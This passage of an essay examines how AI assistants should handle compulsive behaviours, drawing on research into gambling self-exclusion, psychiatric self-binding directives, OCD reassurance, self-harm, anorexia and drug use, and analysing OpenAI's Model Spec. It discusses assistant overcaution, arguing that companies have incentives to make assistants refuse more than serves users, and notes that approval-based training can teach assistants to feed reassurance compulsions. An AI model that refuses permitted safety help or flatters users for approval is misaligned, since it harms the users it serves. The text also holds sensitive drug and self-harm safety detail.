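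American law mostly favors a person's later wishes over his earlier ones. A weight-loss camp can't hold a guest who demands to leave, even if he enrolled because he wanted it to hold him. A vow to oneself isn't legally binding the way a contract with someone else can be. Schelling saw this as a gap in the law, though he wasn't sure he would want to live in a society that enforced such vows.

### Gambling self-exclusion

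Several governments have filled part of the gap for gambling with self-exclusion schemes, in which a person puts his name on a register and gambling companies have to turn him away. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) describes the Swedish version, Spelpaus. The user chooses a period of one to twelve months, and every licensed site checks each login against the register. Australia's BetStop covers online and telephone betting for periods from three months to life. Figures from the Australian media regulator, ACMA (*BetStop*, 2026), show that 65,430 people had registered by the end of June 2026 and about 38% had chosen a lifetime ban. The British scheme, Gamstop (2026), reports that more than half of the 614,738 people now on its register chose its longest term, five years.

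Many of these people gamble anyway. Håkansson and Komzia surveyed 1,505 Swedes who had gambled in the past year. Of the 135 who had used Spelpaus, 49% had gambled while excluded, most often at online casinos; foreign sites don't check the register. A 2020 survey had put the figure at 38%, but it covered only people who gambled online fairly often, so breaches may not have increased. *Self-exclusion from gambling*, a critique of such schemes, cites a study of people under lifetime bans in which only 13% had not gambled at all over about six years.

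Complete abstinence is a demanding test, however, and the schemes look better if cutting down counts. ACMA (2025) surveyed 381 current and former BetStop users, and 96% said they had stopped or reduced their online and telephone betting. Some, but not many, had switched to other forms of gambling, with 16% betting more in person. Only 3% of the people invited took part, and most of those who did were still on the register, so satisfied users are probably overrepresented. *What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm* cites a study in which about a fifth of excluded gamblers stopped entirely and another two thirds cut down. People who sign up may also be ready to gamble less with or without a register, so we can't tell from before-and-after figures how much of the change the register caused.

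A barrier probably helps some people even when they know how to get around it. But an assistant's refusal is a much lower barrier than self-exclusion from gambling venues, since the betting app is on the same phone. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes a self-exclusion scheme covering many venues, in which about a third of members broke their exclusion. The main reason people gave for complying was that getting caught would be embarrassing. An assistant's refusal may lack this deterrent, because users can close the chat without embarrassment.

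### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

A proposal from Schelling's time would have let a psychiatric patient authorize a doctor in advance to commit him to a hospital during a future episode, even if he refused when the time came. Schelling thought it captured his subject almost perfectly. Documents that give this kind of authorization are now called self-binding directives, or Ulysses contracts, and Dutch law has provided for them since 2008 (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*).

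Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, asked people on a British charity's mailing list whether an advance care plan should hold even if its author no longer agreed with it during an episode of illness. Of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 77% thought this was definitely or probably a good idea, and 10% were against it. The researchers analyzed the reasons that 565 of them gave. Among supporters, 89% said that illness distorted their thinking. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Among the 65 opponents, 40% said that their thinking was still valid when they were unwell, and about half had practical worries about writing or applying such a document.

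People who had been through compulsory treatment don't seem to have turned against it. Among supporters, 36% had been detained at least once, compared with 25% of opponents. But fewer than 6% of the people contacted completed the survey, and the question began by saying that some people think the idea is a good one, which may have nudged respondents toward agreeing.

The main safeguard is that the patient doesn't write the directive alone. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that a member of the treatment team also signs it, and that the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances for which they wrote it, so it is very important to establish that those circumstances have arrived. Gergel and colleagues say the main worry is that treatment will start too early, while patients can still decide for themselves, because a directive is meant to start treatment before the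 episode gets worse. A UN disability rights committee rejects this approach entirely and wants to abolish involuntary treatment.

A craving is harder to identify than a manic episode, because it can pass within an evening and the assistant has no colleague who knows the user and can recognize that he is acting out of character. But a mistake by the assistant won't get the user confined, as a mistake about mania can.

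### Whether the earlier self should decide

Schelling reports that Elster proposed a way to tell which self is authentic. One self usually plans ahead and arranges to constrain the other, which is absorbed in the present, and Elster took this as a reason to side with the planner. The gambler fits this description well, because last week he was thinking ahead to tonight and now he is thinking about the game.

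But planning is not a reliable sign of good judgment. Levy observed that some people who relapse spend days finding the money and then the drug. Someone with anorexia may endanger herself by planning her meals far too strictly, and may ask an assistant to refuse her any recipe that breaks the plan.

The earlier self isn't always calm, either. During the 2026 World Cup, Gamstop's registrations typically fell while England were playing and rose afterward, especially on the next working day. That could mean people see their gambling clearly once the excitement has gone, or that some of them sign up out of regret that is no more settled than the excitement was. Schelling was wary of his own sympathy for the person who sets the alarm clock over the one who wants to stay in bed, because he wrote only when he was awake and nobody spoke for the sleepy self. He concluded that both selves may be authentic,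 in which case the problem is how to treat them fairly.

Schelling also listed ways that binding oneself can go wrong. A man who has sworn off cigarettes may learn that he is terminally ill and might as well smoke. Unforeseen emergencies arise. Schelling was most impressed by the objection that other people may force someone into a "voluntary" restriction. A partner standing behind a gambler could have dictated his request, though the gambler might be grateful for that later.

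These are strong objections to a contract that lets others imprison someone, but they are much weaker against a request to an assistant. Ulysses's crew kept him tied up, whereas an assistant that won't pick a team withholds only its own help, and the user can still place his bet without it. Honoring an outdated request delays him by a few minutes, while ignoring one he still means could lead to him losing the rent. The request would also be pointless if it expired as soon as he asked about betting, because that is the situation it was for.

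So the assistant should normally do as he asked last week. This doesn't require a theory of which self is the real one.

### Who can cancel a request, and how soon

The user may reply, "Forget what I said last week." He made the earlier request, so he must be able to withdraw it, but whether the withdrawal should take effect immediately is an open question.

Schemes that let people block their own gambling nearly always delay a request to lift the block. BetStop users must wait three months before applying to leave early, according to Eccles's (2025) *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop*. They then have to discuss the decision with a doctor, psychologist or counselor and sign a declaration that they have done so. The register removes them seven days later, after notifying anyone they named as a support person. Only about 2% of users have cancelled early, but some gambling-harm advocates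 told Eccles that the process was still too easy. Eccles recommended ending an exemption that lets repeat registrants leave at any time. People who exclude themselves from gambling venues in Queensland have 24 hours to change their minds. After that, they must wait a year to cancel, and the cancellation takes another 28 days, according to Business Queensland's *Cancelling or revoking exclusion*. In Malta, a gambling company can agree to end an exclusion early, but the player must still wait at least a day, according to the Malta Gaming Authority's *Remote Gaming*. Most British banks that let customers block gambling payments take 48 or 72 hours to lift the block.

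Schelling explains that even a short delay can stop an impetuous self that stays in control long enough to act on an impulse but not long enough to outlast the wait. A one-day delay is enough to prevent a bet on tonight's game, because the game will be over by then.

When a user first asks not to be helped, the assistant can ask him how long the request should last and how much notice he wants to give before cancelling it. If he doesn't say, a day's notice and an expiry date a few months away seem reasonable. The assistant can't demand a signed declaration and shouldn't try, but it should let only the user himself make or cancel the request.

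The user's request not to be helped with betting doesn't cover every question about betting. If his daughter has probability homework about bookmakers' odds, the assistant should help with it. Schelling imagined a man who had signed up to stay in a cell until he had gone thirty days without smoking, and who now screams to get out. Someone would have to find out why. They could leave him there if he wanted a cigarette, but he might be screaming for another reason.

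### What the request can bar

When the gambler said "If I ask you about betting, say no," he obviously didn't mean that the assistant should refuse to tell him how to block his betting accounts. The assistant has to interpret the request by its purpose, which was to make betting a little harder and keep the assistant from taking part. So it shouldn't pick a team, compare odds or place the bet. It probably shouldn't help him set a spending limit for the night either, since that is still planning to bet, unless he allowed this when he made the request.

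The user's earlier request doesn't rule out responding to danger. If he writes that he has lost the rent and is about to borrow from someone who threatens people who don't pay, the assistant should tell him not to take the loan and help him think about whom to call. If he says he can't see a reason to go on living, last week's message about betting should not affect how the assistant responds.

The two kinds of help are fairly easy to separate in the gambling case, because most of what a bettor asks for is help with the bet. They are harder to separate when the user asks about drugs. Suppose a woman who has been off opioid painkillers for four months once told the assistant, "If I ever ask you about pills, refuse." Tonight she writes that she has bought some, has had a few drinks, and wants to know how many to take.

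Her request rules out answering that question, and the assistant would have good reasons not to give her a number even without it. But it should tell her that alcohol and opioids together can stop her breathing, and that after four months her body can no longer handle what it used to. It should urge her not to be alone, to have naloxone within reach, and to make sure someone calls an ambulance if she can't be woken. People who have stopped are the most likely to have made a request like hers, and they are in particular danger if they start again. If the assistant took "refuse" to mean silence, it would withhold the warning from those who need it most.

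The warning may break the promise as worded, but it doesn't go against her reason for making the request if, like most people in her position, she would want to survive a lapse. Her case becomes difficult only if she foresaw this and wrote, "Don't warn me either. If I know you'll look after me, I'll use."

That can be a reasonable request. Suppose she expects ten bad evenings in a year. If she knows she will get no warnings, she uses on two of them, at 100 units of harm each, for a total of 200. If she knows she will get warnings, she uses on four evenings, at 60 units each, for a total of 240. Warnings make her safer on any evening when she has already decided to use, but expecting them makes the year worse. (If she used on only three evenings, the total would be 180, and she would be better off with the warnings.) The prospect of silence can deter her only if the assistant would actually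 stay silent.

The assistant still has reasons not to agree to this. She is guessing how she will behave and could die if she is wrong, whereas the gambler would only miss a bet if his request turned out to be a mistake. Also, probably few people decide to take a drug because they expect someone to tell them it might stop their breathing. And the assistant can give her most of what she wants by agreeing to leave out general safer-use advice and to speak up only when she describes an immediate danger, such as taking pills on top of alcohol.

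A workable rule is that an advance request can bar help with the act and, if the user says so, routine advice on doing it more safely, but can't bar a short warning of immediate danger to life. Adults are allowed to refuse information, as some patients do when they don't want to hear a prognosis, so the assistant should state this exception when the user makes the request, rather than promise silence. It could write, "I'll refuse to help you use, but if you tell me about something that could kill you, I'll warn you." Self-binding directives work similarly, since the treatment team helps write them and can object to a term before signing.

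### When the lapse has already happened

The gambler might not write until he has lost money. Psychologists who treat addiction distinguish a lapse, such as a first drink or bet after a period of abstinence, from a relapse, a return to the old pattern. Larimer, Palmer and Marlatt (1999), in *Relapse Prevention*, describe how a lapse can lead to a relapse through what Marlatt and a colleague called the abstinence violation effect. A person who blames a lapse on a permanent defect ("I have no willpower") feels guilty and hopeless, may drink more to escape those feelings, and is more likely to give up on abstinence. Someone who blames it on a situation he handled badly can plan to handle it better next time.

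In one study that Larimer and colleagues cite, people who were more committed to absolute abstinence, and who believed more strongly that alcoholism is a disease, were more likely to relapse after a lapse. These people may have differed in other ways, such as how severe their drinking had been. But studies of smokers have found consistent results. *Relapse prevention for addictive behaviors* reports that those with less confidence in themselves in the days after a lapse were more likely to relapse.

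How an assistant should refuse depends partly on whether the user has already lapsed. In two dieting studies reviewed in *A systematic review of ecological momentary assessment studies of appetite and affect*, people felt more guilt and failure during lapses than at other times, but not when they were only tempted. If gamblers are similar, a plain "no" is fairly safe before the first bet. After a gambler has placed that bet, the same "no" could confirm his fear that he has failed, especially if the assistant reminds him of his promise and then ends the conversation. The assistant should still decline to help him win the money back, but it can add that one bet doesn't undo the weeks before it, and ask what set it off and what would help him stop for the night.

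Marlatt's approach also suggests a better advance request. Therapists who use it often give clients a short written plan for a lapse, which tells them to stop, get safely out of the situation and call the therapist as soon as possible. Larimer and colleagues compare the plan to an emergency kit that many clients never open. They report that treatment of this kind doesn't produce more abstinence than other established treatments, but that people who relapse after it often drink less and have fewer problems. When the gambler wrote "say no," the assistant could have asked what he would want if he had already placed a bet, and he might have asked for help stopping after that one.

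## Compulsions that fit the model badly: gambling, rituals, self-harm and disordered eating

A sterile needle removes the risk of infection without changing the injection itself. Whether harm reduction suits another compulsive behavior depends largely on whether the harm can be separated from the act in the same way. The drinker's evening fits fairly well, because he can still drink while taking a taxi to avoid driving drunk and leaving the sleeping pills in the cabinet to avoid a dangerous interaction.

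Other harms are only partly separable from the behavior. A heavy drinker can limit the damage to his liver only by drinking less. That could help him a great deal, but unlike using a needle exchange, it requires him to control something he finds hard to control.

### Gambling and the use of limits

The most obvious harm of gambling is losing money, and the games are designed so that players lose on average. A player's average loss is the size of each bet, times the number of bets an hour, times the hours played, times the share that the house keeps. If a slot game keeps 5% of what people stake, someone who plays 500 spins an hour at $1 each loses $25 an hour on average. The player can't change the 5%, so to lose less he has to make smaller bets, play more slowly or stop sooner.

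Losing $25 gambling may be no worse than paying for a concert. The serious harms come from losing money the gambler needs for something else, or borrowing to win it back. A limit that keeps losses within what he can spare therefore prevents much of the harm even if he continues to gamble, provided he keeps to it.

Canada's Lower-Risk Gambling Guidelines, published in 2021, offer such limits. *Trends in Lower-Risk Gambling by Age and Net Income* explains that people should follow all three limits together, spending no more than 1% of monthly household income, gambling on no more than four days a month, and regularly playing no more than two types of game. For a household with an income of $5,000 a month, the spending limit is $50. The Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction developed the guidelines over four years, using data from more than 60,000 people in eight countries who gamble.

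Researchers derive limits like these from surveys that ask people how much they gamble and whether it has harmed them. For each possible limit, they calculate what share of harmed gamblers are above it and what share of unharmed gamblers are below it. Lowering the limit puts more of the harmed gamblers above it, but also more of the unharmed ones. *The Development of Empirically Derived Australian Low-Risk Gambling Limits* balanced these two effects using surveys of 11,597 people in Tasmania and the Australian Capital Territory. The resulting limits were 20 to 30 gambling sessions a year, two types of gambling, and spending of 380 to 615 Australian dollars a year, or roughly 1% to 2% of a person's gross income.

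People who exceeded the Australian limits were 3 to 20 times as likely to be harmed as people who didn't, but only 7% to 12% of those who exceeded them had been harmed, and there was considerable harm below the limits too. Limits also vary widely between studies. *Striving Towards National Lower-Risk Gambling Guidelines* cites population surveys that put the annual spending limit anywhere from 93 to 720 US dollars, and studies of gambling websites' customers that produced higher limits. These figures are therefore useful as warning signs, but gambling below them shouldn't be treated as safe. They also describe gamblers in general, most of whom can stop when they reach a limit.

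Whether setting a limit makes people lose less is a separate question. According to the Behavioural Insights Team (2026), a British research organization, there were few field experiments on gambling when it set up a research unit on the subject in 2021. In one such experiment, *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, Heirene and Gainsbury (2021) sent messages to randomly chosen customers of gambling websites. Slightly more of these customers set a deposit limit, which caps how much money they can pay into their accounts. Customers who set a limit went on to bet and lose less than those who didn't, but because only the messages were assigned at random, the customers who set one may have been planning to cut down anyway.

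A fairer test compares everyone who was prompted with everyone who wasn't. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, made this comparison among new customers of a Finnish operator, and the prompted customers lost about as much as the others. This may be partly because they could choose a limit of any size. In Britain, the Behavioural Insights Team found that sites typically offered a menu of limits beginning with the largest, sometimes £100,000. When it removed the preset options, the limits customers chose fell by up to 46%.

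Attempts to strengthen the tools have had mixed results. The Behavioural Insights Team tested "commitment devices," meant to help people keep to intentions formed in a calm state. According to Focus Gaming News' *GambleAware study finds safer gambling tools backfire*, fewer customers then used deposit limits, perhaps because setting one had become more of a chore. Limits imposed by the operator don't depend on customers choosing them, but they can be too high to matter. Broda, LaPlante and colleagues (2008), in *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling*, studied 47,000 customers of a betting site that capped deposits. Over two years, only 160 exceeded the cap, and their betting was slightly worse afterward.

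Critics of "responsible gambling" argue that tools like these mainly serve the industry. They say the tools make overspending look like the customer's failure, cost operators little because few people use them, and give governments an excuse not to regulate the games themselves. Operators' conduct supports some of this. *What do they say they are doing?*, an analysis of Swedish operators' plans for protecting customers, found that customers could often bypass a limit by confirming that they could manage a higher one. *Acceptability and Perceived Usefulness of a Digital Gambling Harm Minimization Tool* reports that few customers use the tools, partly because customers think the tools are only for people with gambling problems.

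The critics are probably right about voluntary tools run by companies that profit from their customers' losses. But that doesn't mean limits are useless. The Behavioural Insights Team recommends giving every customer a default deposit limit, so nobody would have to ask for one.

An assistant doesn't profit from a user's losses, but it can't enforce a betting limit. If a user has decided to bet tonight and hasn't asked it to refuse, it can suggest that he pay the rent first, set a deposit limit before he opens the game, and leave his credit cards with someone else. Paying the rent first is gambling's closest equivalent to a sterile needle, because he can still bet but can't lose that money. A spending limit he has to enforce himself will help less, because compulsive gamblers have trouble stopping. If he keeps raising his limits, self-exclusion will probably suit him better.

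### Reassurance in obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have distressing, unwanted thoughts (obsessions) and try to relieve the distress through repeated acts (compulsions). Suppose a woman drives over a bump and keeps fearing that she has hit someone. She goes back, finds nothing, and at home asks an assistant whether a driver could hit a person without noticing. It tells her, truthfully, that this is very unlikely. She feels better for ten minutes, then wonders whether she described the bump correctly and asks again.

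When a user compulsively seeks reassurance, it is hard to find a harm that can be separated from the behavior, as the harm of a dirty needle can be separated from drug use. Asking is the compulsion, and the relief she gets from the answer makes her more likely to ask again. A kinder or more detailed answer gives her more relief, so the usual ways of improving an answer could make this one more harmful. Some rituals do have separable harms. Someone who washes her hands until they bleed can switch to a gentler soap, but her fear of contamination will be as strong as before.

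Reassurance can increase the woman's distress even within a single evening, as these invented figures illustrate. If nobody answers her question, she suffers 10 units of distress before the fear fades. Each time she gets an answer, she suffers only 2 units, but the doubt comes back. By the sixth answer, she has suffered 12 units and practiced the ritual six more times.

The standard psychological treatment for obsessive–compulsive disorder, exposure and response prevention, asks patients to face what they fear without performing the ritual. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) describes the current theory of how it works. A patient expects a disaster, or expects that she won't be able to stand the doubt. She goes without the ritual and finds that she was wrong. The old fear remains, but a new association with safety competes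 with it. Reassurance ends the uncertainty before she can learn this, so therapists withhold it and teach relatives to do the same.

Relatives usually do the opposite. *An Evaluation of Family-Based Treatment for OCD in Japan* reports that more than 95% of patients' families accommodate the disorder by giving reassurance, joining in rituals or helping patients avoid what they fear. A review, *Social Support and Symptom Severity Among Patients With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, found 17 studies that compared accommodation with severity. In 16, patients whose relatives accommodated more had more severe OCD.

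These correlations don't show which causes which, because sicker patients presumably also demand more from their families. Treatment studies are a little more informative. *Closing the Gap for Children with OCD* reports that children whose families accommodate more beforehand tend to do worse in treatment. It also cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies of 1,727 young people, in which treatment that involved the family reduced symptoms. Family treatment changes several things at once, but the results fit the theory that accommodation helps maintain the disorder.

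Relatives eventually get tired or annoyed when asked for reassurance, but Friars and Flynn (2025), in *Generative AI and reassurance-seeking in OCD*, point out that chatbots give none of the social cues that a person has asked enough. Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, analyzed 100 posts about AI from an online OCD forum, 31 of which described compulsions involving it. Many of these posters knew they were performing a compulsion and asked how to stop. One thought friends had noticed an improvement, but the poster had only moved the questions to ChatGPT. Another insisted that reassurance from AI always ended the spiral. Barkhuff coded the posts alone, and people who are happy with a chatbot have less reason to write to a forum about it, so the posts can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

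The drinker's wish to be safe if he drinks gave the assistant a reason to help him. Barkhuff's posters also disown their craving, but a wish to seek reassurance safely would mean little, because there isn't a safer way to be reassured for the ninth time.

Chatbots look better in simulated conversations. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, had one AI model play users with various psychiatric problems in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, while another model scored the replies. The chatbots' behavior caused the least concern with simulated users who had OCD and with those who wanted reassurance. They did worse when a simulated user with OCD tried to become dependent on them. However, each conversation lasted at most ten exchanges, while a real user can bring the same fear to new chats for months.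 The nine models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether reassurance from a chatbot interferes with treatment. Reassurance feels helpful, which is why people come back for it, so users' own ratings won't settle the question. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a survey at a German clinic, found that patients with anxiety disorders used chatbots more than other patients and more often found them helpful in a crisis. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), a three-year self-study of panic attacks, found that an answer from ChatGPT could be comforting and still leave a wish to check again. The study proposes that designers aim for "closure," meaning that the person stops checking, and that they look for it in what happens after the chat.

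An assistant can't recognize a compulsion from one question, and most people who ask whether they could have hit someone just want to know, so the woman should get a straight answer the first time. Zaboski and colleagues suggest looking at how the person decides when to stop. Someone who needs help with a task stops when the task is done, while someone seeking reassurance stops when the answer feels right. When she asks a third version of the question with no new facts, the assistant can tell her that it has already answered, that the doubt seems to return after each answer, and that it would rather help her sit with the doubt for a while. Karr (2026), a psychologist who treats OCD, has clients set a timer when they feel the urge to ask, starting with five minutes.

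Refusing reassurance is not the same as exposure therapy, which patients agree to and a therapist plans. Zaboski and colleagues also warn that never answering isn't ideal, and that a person who can't get reassurance from a chatbot may go to a search engine or a relative instead. Refusal works better when the user has asked for it in advance, and some patients instruct their chatbots to decline reassurance. The chatbots don't always comply, and a distressed user can open a new chat. Testing whether the block still works can also become a ritual.

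Timing may matter as much as wording. When Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first seriously worrying reply in a simulated conversation with a safer one, the chatbot's replies remained less worrying for at least five more exchanges. That result covers all the simulated disorders, not only OCD, but it suggests that the pattern is worth noticing within the first few questions.

### Self-harm

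Self-harm means deliberately injuring oneself, with or without wanting to die. Many people do it to cope with overwhelming emotions. Some of the harm can be prevented even if the self-injury continues, since good care can keep a wound from becoming infected. Mental health services use the term "harm minimization" for this kind of care and for a wide range of other practices.

In *Harm minimisation for the management of self-harm*, Cliffe, Pitman and colleagues (2021) searched a large London mental health service's records from 2008 to 2019. Of 22,736 patients who had harmed themselves, 693 (3%) had notes mentioning harm minimization. The researchers judged that 92% of these patients had found it helpful.

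This is limited support for safer self-injury, because only 9% of the mentions concerned limiting physical damage. In more than half, the patient had replaced the injury with something else, and nearly a quarter were too vague to classify. Clinicians wrote the notes and may not have recorded failures. A few patients reported that a substitute had led back to self-harm. Cliffe and colleagues cite another British study, in which about equal numbers of the 126 young people found harm minimization helpful, found it unhelpful or were indifferent. There were no randomized trials.

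The patients who used harm minimization were also less likely to have needed hospital admission for self-harm (14% versus 30%). Harm minimization may have protected them, or clinicians may have offered it mainly to patients at lower risk.

The moral dispute is whether clinicians should ever let a patient keep injuring himself under an agreed plan. Patrick Sullivan argued in *Should healthcare professionals sometimes allow harm?* (2017) that they sometimes should, if this leads to less harm overall. Making someone stop can take away his way of coping before he has another, and defenders of harm minimization worry that his distress and injuries will then get worse. Hanna Pickard and the psychiatrist Steve Pearce replied in *Balancing costs and benefits* (2017) that the balance doesn't favor the practice outside community settings, which rules it out on hospital wards.

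The ward setting does matter, because what staff permit may affect other vulnerable patients, and staff are there to help someone through the urge. Sullivan's argument is more convincing for a person living at home, whom nobody can watch all day. An assistant's user is usually at home too, so Pickard and Pearce's objection may seem not to apply.

But a plan in the community depends on a clinician who knows the patient, has asked him about suicide, and will see him again next week, whereas an assistant has only the user's messages. A user who has harmed himself many times without wanting to die may feel differently tonight. Cliffe and colleagues also report practitioners' fear that teaching people to injure themselves less dangerously could help someone cause a severe or fatal injury. The same information can be used to limit an injury or to make it worse, and the person asking may not know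 which he will want to do an hour later.

Company rules generally forbid assistants from giving advice on how to self-harm, and these seem to be good reasons for the ban, but they don't justify ending the conversation. The assistant can ask the user what has happened and whether he is thinking of killing himself, encourage him to put distance between himself and anything he might use, and help him contact someone. If he has already hurt himself, it should tell him how to care for the wound and when to go to a hospital. This advice reduces harm in almost the same way as a sterile needle, and it can't contribute to an injury that has already happened.

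### Disordered eating

People with anorexia nervosa restrict what they eat until they are dangerously underweight, and they usually have an intense fear of gaining weight. *Harm reduction in severe and long-standing Anorexia Nervosa* (Birch, Downs and Ayton, 2024) reviews a proposal for patients who have been ill for years and whose treatment has repeatedly failed. Clinicians would stop pressing these patients to recover fully and would agree with them on a weight that is below the healthy range but allows a tolerable life. By one estimate, 20% to 30% of people with anorexia have the long-standing form, though researchers' definitions range from three years of illness to more than ten.

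One reason for partial goals is to spare patients suffering. Repeated admissions are miserable and sometimes involuntary, and patients who expect another one may avoid care altogether. *Embodiment as a Paradigm for Understanding and Treating SE-AN*, which draws on interviews with women with long-term anorexia, asks whether it is ethical to put cure ahead of their quality of life. Birch and colleagues cite an article by Bianchi and others that found no ethical barrier to harm reduction for eating disorders in general.

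However, almost none of the harm from starvation can be separated from the starvation itself. Sterile equipment makes an injection safer at any dose of heroin, but being underweight damages the heart, bones and brain even if a doctor has agreed to it. Birch and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study of 1,648 people, some of them healthy, in which patients who had regained part of their lost weight had recovered much, but not all, of their lost brain tissue. Partial weight gain therefore helps, just as drinking less helps a drinker's liver. Regular monitoring can also catch some emergencies, although patients who seem stable can decline suddenly.

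Birch and colleagues found no randomized trials of harm reduction for this group. One community program reported fewer symptoms and modest weight gain, but no significant change in its main goal, quality of life. Only 15 of its patients had anorexia. A trial of two talking therapies with similar aims enrolled 63 patients with long-standing illness, and both their symptoms and their quality of life improved. Other research has found that ordinary treatment can work about as well for people who have been ill for many years as for those who became ill recently, which weakens the main reason for giving up on recovery.

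James Downs, who co-wrote the review, had anorexia and spent nearly a decade at a very low weight. He writes that clinicians told him he would probably always have the illness in some form, and that he never got the chance to find out how he would feel if he were properly nourished. When he later was, many of his symptoms went away. During hospital admissions for dangerously low potassium, he would warn the staff that he would later want to leave, and ask them not to let him. When he did want to leave, he could still explain the risk to his heart eloquently, and the staff decided that he had decision-making capacity. They followed his later wishes over what was, in effect, an advance request.

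Birch and colleagues conclude that partial goals are acceptable as a stage of treatment but not as its endpoint. A patient who won't accept full treatment may agree to a smaller step, come to trust the clinicians, and later want more. Birch and colleagues worry that underfunded services will offer harm reduction because it is cheaper, and that some patients will accept it because it lets the illness continue. Both worries seem reasonable, though a service that insists on full recovery may lose the patient altogether.

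Little is known about how often AI assistants fail people with eating disorders. In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew a chatbot called Tessa after users reported that it had given them dieting advice. Tessa was a specialized product, much simpler than today's assistants. In a discussion published by ADAA, an American association for anxiety and depression, clinicians worry that patients will ask chatbots about their meals, their looks or whether a habit is okay, and that the chatbots will be too affirming. These questions resemble reassurance seeking in OCD, and a kind answer may likewise bring only brief relief.

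If a user asks how to restrict her eating more safely, any plan an assistant gives her would help her restrict. The assistant can tell her that fainting, chest pain or an irregular heartbeat needs urgent care. It should also warn her that returning to normal eating after prolonged starvation can be dangerous and requires a doctor's help. It can support a partial goal that leads toward recovery, such as getting through one meal or keeping tomorrow's appointment. It shouldn't help her choose a low target weight, because even clinicians who do this examine the patient and test her blood.

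### When the model transfers

Risk-reducing help suits a request when some of the harm can be prevented without stopping the act, the person will probably go ahead whatever the assistant replies, and the help doesn't itself feed the compulsion.

Harm reduction isn't justified just because the person will act anyway. The woman who fears that she hit someone will almost certainly ask somebody for reassurance tonight, but the assistant could still harm her by giving it. It also isn't enough that the harm can be separated from the behavior. If a gambler is only toying with the idea of betting, a detailed plan for betting within his means could draw him into it, even if the plan would protect his rent.

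How far a harm can be separated from the behavior that causes it also depends on who is helping. A clinic can treat wounds, test blood and notice missed appointments, so it can take risks with a patient that an assistant, which can only write to her, should not. An assistant can therefore copy much of what a drugs worker says about drinking but little of what a specialist team does about anorexia.

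Feeding the compulsion is the hardest failure for a company to notice, because it can look like success. A user who gets reassurance is grateful and comes back. If the company trains its assistant on users' approval, it may teach the assistant to give more reassurance.

The conditions apply to requests, not diagnoses. Someone with OCD who has taken a sleeping pill and then drunk whisky needs a plain warning about the combination, as anyone would. If the same person has taken nothing and asks for the ninth time whether a trace of a pill could have got into their glass, another answer would only continue the ritual.

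## What AI assistants are told to do and how they perform

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long description of how their assistants should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec consists mostly of rules and sample conversations, while Anthropic's constitution relies more on the judgment of its assistant, Claude. Under either document, an assistant could give the drinker some safety advice for tonight, but it is less clear what the assistant should tell someone who plans to take an illegal drug.

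### What happens when a user admits drug use

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Nobody in a conversation can override a root-level rule. Users can switch off a user-level rule by asking, and even hints in the conversation can override a guideline.

The drinker's plan is legal, so the main rules that apply to him are about safety and tone. Under one root-level rule, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm by suggesting precautions, without judging the user. Under user-level guidance on mental health, it should also acknowledge his feelings, avoid "normalizing harmful behavior," and never quit the conversation. The phrase about normalizing comes right after a warning against unrealistic reassurance, so the more natural reading is that the assistant shouldn't tell him the evening is nothing to worry about, but can still tell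 him not to drive. An assistant that read the phrase very strictly might refuse to discuss drinking at all.

A woman might write that she is going to take cocaine at a party tonight and ask how to lower the risk. Another root-level rule forbids the assistant to facilitate illicit behavior, which includes giving guidance or actionable steps and improving the user's existing plan. Once a user has stated an illicit intent, the assistant should refuse even information it would give in another context, because helping would be an "implicit endorsement." OpenAI's example is a question about the volume of a bomb with a radius of one meter. The assistant should calculate it for someone who merely asks, but not for someone who says he wants to buy enough explosives to build the bomb.

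This reasoning suits bombs much better than cocaine. Knowing the volume helps the bomb maker hurt other people and makes no one safer, while the woman is asking how to avoid being hurt. But the same rule covers both of them, and read literally, it penalizes her for explaining why she wants to know. She would probably have got a fuller answer if she had asked which drugs are dangerous to combine with cocaine without mentioning the party.

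The rule does allow a useful reply, because the assistant may give neutral facts about the possible consequences of an illicit act. OpenAI separately promises ChatGPT's users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. So the assistant could tell her what a drugs worker would want her to know, which is that cocaine and alcohol together strain the heart more than either does alone, that street cocaine sometimes contains fentanyl, and that she should call an ambulance if she has chest pain.

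"It may contain fentanyl" describes a consequence, but the next sentence of the reply, "test it first, and have naloxone within reach," improves her plan. An assistant could reasonably read the rule as forbidding that advice, which is safer-use information in its most practical form. OpenAI also says that an assistant should default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. That default is sensible for software that might delete files or send money, but here it would mean withholding a warning from someone who has said she is about to take the drug.

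The assistant should also never ask a user to clarify her intent in order to decide whether to refuse. This is a good rule, since asking would mostly teach people to lie. The assistant can still ask questions for the reason a drugs worker does, to find out what else someone has taken and whether she will be alone. But people who have been refused after an honest answer will probably give fewer honest answers. If the woman leaves out tonight's plan, she may also leave out her anxiety medication, and then the assistant can't warn her about an interaction.

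She has another reason to be guarded. OpenAI says in its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect in November, that it monitors use and that people who break its rules may lose access. It promises privacy safeguards, and asking a safety question is not obviously a violation. Still, an assistant tied to an email address and a payment card offers less anonymity than the Liverpool needle exchange, which accepted false names.

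One of the Model Spec's three goals is to keep OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting the company from legal and reputational harm, and OpenAI listed the same goal in March 2026 when it explained its approach. The British institute behind the glue-sniffing leaflet faced similar pressure. A company that expects to be blamed for what its assistant writes, but rarely for what the assistant leaves out, has a reason to make it refuse more often than would be best for users.

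### Self-harm, eating disorders and mania

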